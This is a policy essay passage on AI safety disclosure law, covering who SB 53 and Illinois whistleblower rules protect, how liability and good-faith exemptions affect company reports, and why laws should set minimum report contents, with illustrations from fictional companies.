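Employees may know that a report is false long before an outsider could find out. California and Illinois therefore protect some of them when they disclose problems. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) describes the protected group as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. ZwillGen adds that developers may not adopt rules that prevent these employees from disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that:

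- the developer's activities endanger public health or safety; or
- the developer has violated the Act.

Developers must tell these employees about their rights, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In Illinois, the company must also give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of covered employees' reports. The summary will show outsiders how much staff use the law, but not which company they complained about.

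The definition leaves out many people who could spot a false report. At the fictional Company X, about 40 engineers used Model J without knowing whether anyone had tested it. An engineer who later noticed that the model was missing from the company's list would not be covered unless safety was part of their job. An outside contractor hired to attack the model would not be covered either, and nor would an accountant who saw computing bills for an undisclosed training run.

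California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees who report a suspected violation of the law. It would probably protect the engineer who reported the missing model, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. It would help less if someone reported a danger that broke no rule. SB 53 covers such reports, but only for the narrower group of employees. The EU's reporting channel is open to people working with AI providers, so a contractor could use it.

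Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to everyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors. This would lead to more mistaken complaints, since people outside the safety team may not know that a test took place. Officials can resolve these by checking the test records, which takes much less work than dealing with a problem discovered after a release. Protection works best when company reports are specific, because staff can recognise "we tested all nine models" as false more easily than "we take testing seriously".

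### Whether liability makes companies say less

After its audit, the fictional Company Y, which had promised outside tests of every model, already had a reason to promise less. Fines would strengthen that reason. If the company releases 20 models a year and each test has an independent 5% chance of not taking place, it has a 64% chance of breaking its promise at least once a year and risking a fine.

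Liability could also discourage companies from publishing bad news. When METR asked Anthropic for details of an earlier assurance about training, the company found a mistake in it and revised the report. A company that expected a lawsuit over every error might have refused to answer. There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is. Anthropic's compliance framework, which California can enforce, is much less detailed than its voluntary policy. Liability may be one reason, but the two documents also have different purposes.

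Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code exempts a false statement from liability if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company publishes a low virology score for its model and later discovers that a software fault had cut the model's answers short. The exemption should apply if the company had checked its software in the usual way, but not if an engineer had reported the fault before publication and managers ignored it. Because the statement must be reasonable, a company also cannot avoid liability simply by never checking its claims.

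The exemption covers false statements, but not failures to comply with a framework. A company that honestly reports missing one of 20 promised tests could still be fined for the missed test. Fines for noncompliance are therefore more likely than fines for false statements to make companies promise less. California bases each fine on the severity of the violation, so officials could treat a breach that a company promptly disclosed as much less severe than one it concealed. Giving companies a short period to correct honest errors without penalty would also help, provided that they publish the correction and its cause.

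US securities law protects company forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings about what could prove them wrong. A similar rule would suit the EU, where companies forecast when they will reach the next risk tier. Without one, companies might give ranges too wide to ever be wrong.

Requiring reports to include minimum contents is the more important safeguard, because it prevents companies from escaping liability by leaving things out. If the law requires a company to report the number of models, the number tested by outsiders and the reason for each gap in outside testing, the company cannot substitute a general statement of commitment to safety. The penalty for omitting a required figure should be at least as high as the penalty for getting it wrong, or companies will omit the figures they are least sure of.

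Rules on what a report must contain do more to keep facts in it than to keep its promises ambitious. Legislators should directly require any safeguard they consider essential, so that a careful company takes on no extra liability by promising it.
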